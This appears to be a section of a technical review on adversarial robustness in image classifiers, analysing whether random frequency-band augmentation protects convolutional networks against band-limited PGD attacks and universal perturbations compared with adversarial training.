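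Fawzi and colleagues plotted slices through the boundaries of three networks and found that the boundaries were nearly flat, except where several classes meet. But they studied ordinary networks, and training can change the shape of the boundary. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found an exception, an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits that resisted small attacks better than an ordinary network but did no better in random noise.

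The formula also assumes that the random change has no preferred direction. Amplitude-Phase Recombination makes large changes that follow the amplitudes of real pictures, so its effect may differ from that of noise. It leaves the phases unchanged, and an attacker who alters them moves the picture at right angles to every small change in amplitude.

### Why random changes give training little to correct

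The gap matters even more for training than for a single prediction. Training lowers the average loss, and random changes that raise and lower the margin equally often mostly cancel in the average. Only the curvature of the loss remains. For a two-class network with score f, the loss rises on average by

½ · p(1 − p) · ε²‖∇f_B‖² / k

where p is the probability of the correct class and ∇f_B is the part of the score's gradient inside the band. This is the same kind of penalty that Mixup adds, but here k divides it.

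Suppose p is 0.9 and the worst change in the band lowers the score by 1. That change raises the loss by about 0.16, from 0.105 to 0.264. Random changes of the same length in a band with 300 dimensions raise the average loss by only 0.00015, about a thousandth as much. Training on these random changes can therefore lower the loss far more by correcting ordinary mistakes than by reducing the network's sensitivity in this band.

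Xie and colleagues give the corresponding formula for an attacker restricted to any set of directions V. For a small L2 budget η, the average worst-case loss is approximately

average loss + η · E[ ‖∇L_V‖ ]

where ∇L_V is the part of the loss gradient inside V. They used it to study changes of colour, but V could equally be a frequency band. The penalty for worst-case changes is proportional to the budget, while the penalty for random changes is proportional to the budget's square. Reducing the size of the changes in training therefore weakens the effect of random augmentation especially quickly.

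### What single-wave tests leave open

The same calculation applies to single waves. Suppose a band contains 500 independent waves and the network is equally sensitive to each. One wave of length ε shifts the margin by ε·‖g_B‖/√500. An attacker can instead combine all 500 waves, giving each the right sign and a length of ε/√500. The combined perturbation also has length ε, but it shifts the margin by ε·‖g_B‖, about 22 times as much as any single wave.

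The advantage is smaller if the network is much more sensitive to a few waves than to the rest. If one wave accounts for a quarter of the squared sensitivity, combining it with the others only doubles the shift that wave alone produces. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) showed that single waves can fool several types of ImageNet network when added to every picture, so ordinary networks are probably more sensitive to some waves than to others.

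Training on single waves can remove such peaks while barely reducing the network's sensitivity to combinations of waves. Suppose a network has a sensitivity of 10 to one wave and 1 to each of the other 499. Its combined sensitivity is √(100 + 499), or about 24.5. If training lowers the peak from 10 to 1, the combined sensitivity falls only to 22.4. A test that tries one wave at a time would show a tenfold improvement, but an attacker who combined the waves would need a perturbation only 9% longer than before.

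Soklaski and colleagues' training removed one peak and also greatly reduced the error under an average wave. How much it weakened combinations of waves is unknown, and two rough calculations give very different answers.

The more favourable estimate assumes that training weakened combinations of waves as much as it weakened single waves. At a strength of 4, the worst single wave caused a 44% error rate in the network trained with waves. That wave has an L2 length of about 6.9 across all three colour channels. If combining waves is 22 times as effective, a combination with a length of about 0.3 would cause the same error rate. This is within the usual L2 budget of 0.5, and the network would still classify about half of the pictures correctly.

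The less favourable calculation is based on the strongest training waves, which had a total length of about 3.5. If waves of this length covered all 3,072 dimensions evenly, each would typically shift the margin by 3.5/√3072, or about 0.06, times the length of the gradient. An attacker can get the same shift with a perturbation of length 0.06, about an eighth of the usual budget. By this measure, the training prepared the network only for very weak attacks.

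An ordinary L2 PGD attack could be used to decide between them. It already combines waves, because waves of every frequency, with a free choice of phase and colour channel, can add up to any pattern. Soklaski and colleagues tested only one wave at a time. They left for future work whether their training also protects against other universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns that fool a network when added to almost any picture. They also asked whether resistance to single waves reliably predicts resistance to corruptions made up of many waves.

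### Universal perturbations tuned to a band

Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, built patterns that would suit this test. Each pattern is the same for every picture, like the worst single wave in Soklaski and colleagues' test, but it can adjust thousands of coefficients.

They divide each ImageNet picture into 8 by 8 pixel blocks and apply the DCT to each block, which gives 64 frequencies per block. They call the ten lowest "low", the ten highest "high" and the other 44 "middle". The attack goes through 10,000 training pictures and adjusts the pattern whenever it fails to fool the network on one of them. Each frequency has its own limit, based on how large a change a person would notice. People notice coarse patterns more easily than very fine ones, so the limit is about 69 for the highest frequency and as low as 6 for some of the low ones.

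The table shows the fooling rate, the share of 50,000 new pictures whose predicted label changes when the pattern is added. The ordinary universal perturbation may change each pixel value by up to 10/255.

| Pattern | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary universal perturbation | 84.8% | 84.2% | 69.4% |
| Middle frequencies only | 86.4% | 84.9% | 72.8% |
| Middle and high frequencies | 90.1% | 91.7% | 82.3% |
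| All frequencies | 93.5% | 93.6% | 85.8% |

A pattern confined to the middle band fooled these networks slightly more often than the ordinary perturbation. Patterns confined to low or high frequencies worked much less well, but this doesn't show that the networks were most sensitive to the middle band, because that band contains more than four times as many frequencies as either of the others and each frequency has its own limit. The comparison with the ordinary perturbation is also inexact, because the band patterns have no fixed limit on the change to a pixel.

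The patterns also transferred better to other networks. A middle-and-high-frequency pattern computed on a ResNet-152 had an average fooling rate of 75.0% across five networks, including the ResNet-152 itself, compared with 57.2% for the ordinary perturbation.

Deng and Karam also tested three networks protected by a defence that Borkar and colleagues had designed against universal perturbations. The defended VGG16 had 66.3% accuracy without an attack, 62.5% under the ordinary perturbation and 51.1% under the pattern that used all frequencies. The same pattern lowered the accuracy of the defended GoogLeNet by about nine points and that of the defended ResNet-152 by about five. Borkar ran these tests on his own networks, so Deng and Karam probably computed the patterns without using the defence, and an attacker who did use it might do more damage. The results show that a defence can work well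 against one family of universal patterns and much less well against another. None of the networks had Fourier or DCT augmentation.

### Adaptive attacks on frequency-based defences

If a defence filters or compresses each input picture, an adaptive attacker has to find usable gradients through that step. Augmentation used only in training adds no such step at test time, so white-box PGD already attacks the whole system. The attacker can still adapt by choosing the frequency band, loss and starting points to suit the network.

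Attackers do not always need to adapt to a filter. Sharma and colleagues fooled the competition defences with perturbations computed without the preprocessing step. Ford and colleagues suggest first testing a defence on images with random noise. They tested JPEG compression and several other published defences that stronger attacks had already broken, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. The test is less informative for a network trained on noise, which should do better on noisy images even if an adversarial perturbation can still fool it.

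Xie and colleagues tested two frequency-based defences, with mixed results. One of them, FACE, compresses each frequency band of the input image differently. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-34 with FACE had 93.4% accuracy on clean images but 0% under a 100-step PGD attack at 8/255. Accuracy under attack was also 0% on two other datasets and with a second type of network, and it never exceeded 1.3% at an L2 budget of 0.5.

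Xie and colleagues also tested DAT, Li's adversarial training with generated amplitudes. Its accuracy under the L-infinity attack was 0.2% with a ResNet-34 and 33.5% with a small network that combines convolutions and a transformer. These results are weak evidence about DAT as Li designed it, because they trained it against seven kinds of attack at once, five of them changes of colour. The attacks in these tests could use any frequency, so the results don't show which band was weak.

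The closest example of an adaptive attack on a frequency-based defence is Xie and colleagues' test of their own method, TaFD, which chooses its weights by guessing the family of attack. They gave the attacker two goals, a wrong label and a wrong guess about the family:

L_attack = L_label + λ · L_family

A larger λ puts more weight on making the guess wrong. Under the L-infinity attack, the guess became wrong for almost every picture, but the network's robust accuracy did not fall.

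Xie and colleagues suggest two reasons. A perturbation that imitates another family may reach weights that can resist its new form, and optimising for imitation also makes the attack less effective at changing the label. If the second reason is the main one, the experiment tested a weakened attack. They also report accuracy separately for each λ. A stricter test would count a picture as robust only if it survived every value of λ, just as AutoAttack requires a picture to survive all four of its attacks. The attacker could also try to target each set of weights in turn, changing the picture so that it reaches those weights and fools them.

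### The experiment that would decide

It is hard to find a published test that attacks a Fourier- or DCT-augmented network within the frequency band its training covered. Researchers have restricted attacks to single bands on ordinary and adversarially trained networks, but they have attacked frequency-augmented networks with single waves or with perturbations that could use any frequency. Restricting an attack on a frequency-augmented network to the band covered in training would directly test whether the augmentation protects against attacks in that band.

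An experiment could use the lowest 10 by 10 block of DCT coefficients in each colour channel of CIFAR-10 pictures, a band with 300 dimensions. One network would train with crops and flips alone. Others would add random noise in the band at several strengths, single waves from the band, or random combinations of those waves. A final network would train on the worst change in the band, found afresh for each picture. Every version would use the same architecture and number of passes through the training data, and would be trained several times to measure chance variation.

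The tester would then attack each network with many-step PGD inside the band and search for the shortest L2 perturbation that changes the label of each picture. Sharma and colleagues' procedure is a good one to follow. They applied the mask inside the loss, so the gradient accounted for it, and again to the finished perturbation. Their random masks, averaged over three draws, would make a useful control, because attacking 300 randomly chosen coefficients would show whether any protection is specific to the trained band. The tester could also run the DCT version of AutoAttack, which *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* used on both single frequencies and whole ranges.

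The DCT of a sum is the sum of the DCTs, so adding a perturbation to an image changes only the coefficients that are nonzero in the perturbation. But any pixel values that end up below 0 or above 1 must be clipped, and clipping adds other frequencies. The tester should therefore check how much of the final perturbation still lies in the band.

For each network, the tester should also measure how long a random change in the band must be to alter the label. In a linear classifier, this length stays about 17 times that of the shortest attack. If augmentation greatly increases this length but hardly lengthens the shortest attack, it has made the network more robust only to random changes. If the shortest attack grows from about 0.1 to beyond 0.5, random augmentation does defend against attacks in that band, and further tests could check whether it weakens the network in other bands.

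### Stronger noise does help

According to the linear formula, random changes can shift the margin as much as an attack does if they are large enough. Noise that adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to each of the band's k coefficients has a length of about σ√k. It shifts the margin by about σ·‖g_B‖, as much as the worst change of length σ, whatever the size of the band. To prepare a network for attacks of length 0.5, the trainer would need noise with a standard deviation of about 0.5 in each coefficient.

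Goodfellow and colleagues' noise was far too weak by this standard. On 784-pixel images, it would typically shift the output of a linear unit with weights of equal size by only 1/28 as much as their attack would.

Ford and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a second network on ImageNet with much stronger noise. They drew the noise level at random for each picture, up to a standard deviation of 0.4 in their main comparison. When they attacked the networks with 100-step PGD, training on noise had made them moderately more robust to small attacks, though adversarial training did better on CIFAR-10.

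Their explanation starts with an exact relation for linear classifiers. If a network misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of a picture, the nearest error lies at a distance of

−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

which is essentially the formula for the certified radius in randomized smoothing. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away, although the noise itself has a length of 5.54 on a CIFAR-10 picture. When Ford and colleagues measured both quantities on several networks, most test pictures came close to this line.

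The relation shows why strong noise is more useful than weak noise. To keep its nearest error at least 0.5 away, a linear network must misclassify fewer than three in ten million noisy copies at σ = 0.1, but it can still misclassify up to 10.6% at σ = 0.4. Ordinary training can measure and correct an error rate of 10%, but an error as rare as three in ten million would almost never occur during training.

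Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found a larger benefit on an artificial image-classification task with almost unlimited training data. Adversarial errors fell by 90% when they allowed only perturbations that produced another valid image for the task. Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect without that restriction on the attacker. The remaining errors were mostly close to the true class boundary, where people would also find the images difficult. The limited supply of real photographs may explain part of the difference from Ford and colleagues' moderate gain.

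In one of Ford and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training pictures correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures. The remaining errors imply that adversarial examples exist nearby. If any classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies of a picture wrong, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that at least half of the copies lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. This also holds when the noise and the attack are confined to one frequency band. If noise with σ = 0.1 in a band of 300 dimensions causes 1% errors, at least half of the noisy pictures have an adversarial perturbation in that band of length 0.23 or less, about an eighth of the length of the noise. The theorem does not guarantee that the clean picture has one.

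Strong noise also hides information that the network uses. With σ = 0.5, noise in a band of 300 dimensions has a length of about 8.7. The part of a picture in a high-frequency band may have a length of only about 1.2, so the noise would hide it and the network would learn to ignore the band. This could work well if the band holds only fine detail of little use. Low frequencies hold most of a picture's information, so noise strong enough to match the attacker there would also make many pictures hard to recognise.

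### Choosing the worst change during training

The trainer can avoid such strong noise by searching for harmful changes of the permitted size, but a random search is inefficient. In a linear network with a band of 300 dimensions, the most harmful of ten random changes does on average only 9% as much harm as the worst possible change, and the most harmful of 1,000 does 19% as much. One gradient calculation gives the worst direction exactly.

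Training on that direction is adversarial training with the perturbation confined to the band. For small budgets, it adds the penalty ε·‖∇L_B‖ to the loss, where ∇L_B is the part of the loss gradient inside the band. This directly lowers the network's sensitivity in the band, and the factor of √k disappears. This is how the networks in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* became resistant to attacks in the bands they were trained on.

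Augmentation is attractive because it adds little computation, and band-limited training loses that advantage. Seven steps of PGD per picture require seven extra forward and backward passes through the network, while adding random waves requires none. A single step takes less computation but risks the catastrophic overfitting that FGSM training can cause. The trainer also has to choose which bands to include, because the penalty does not reduce the part of the gradient outside them.
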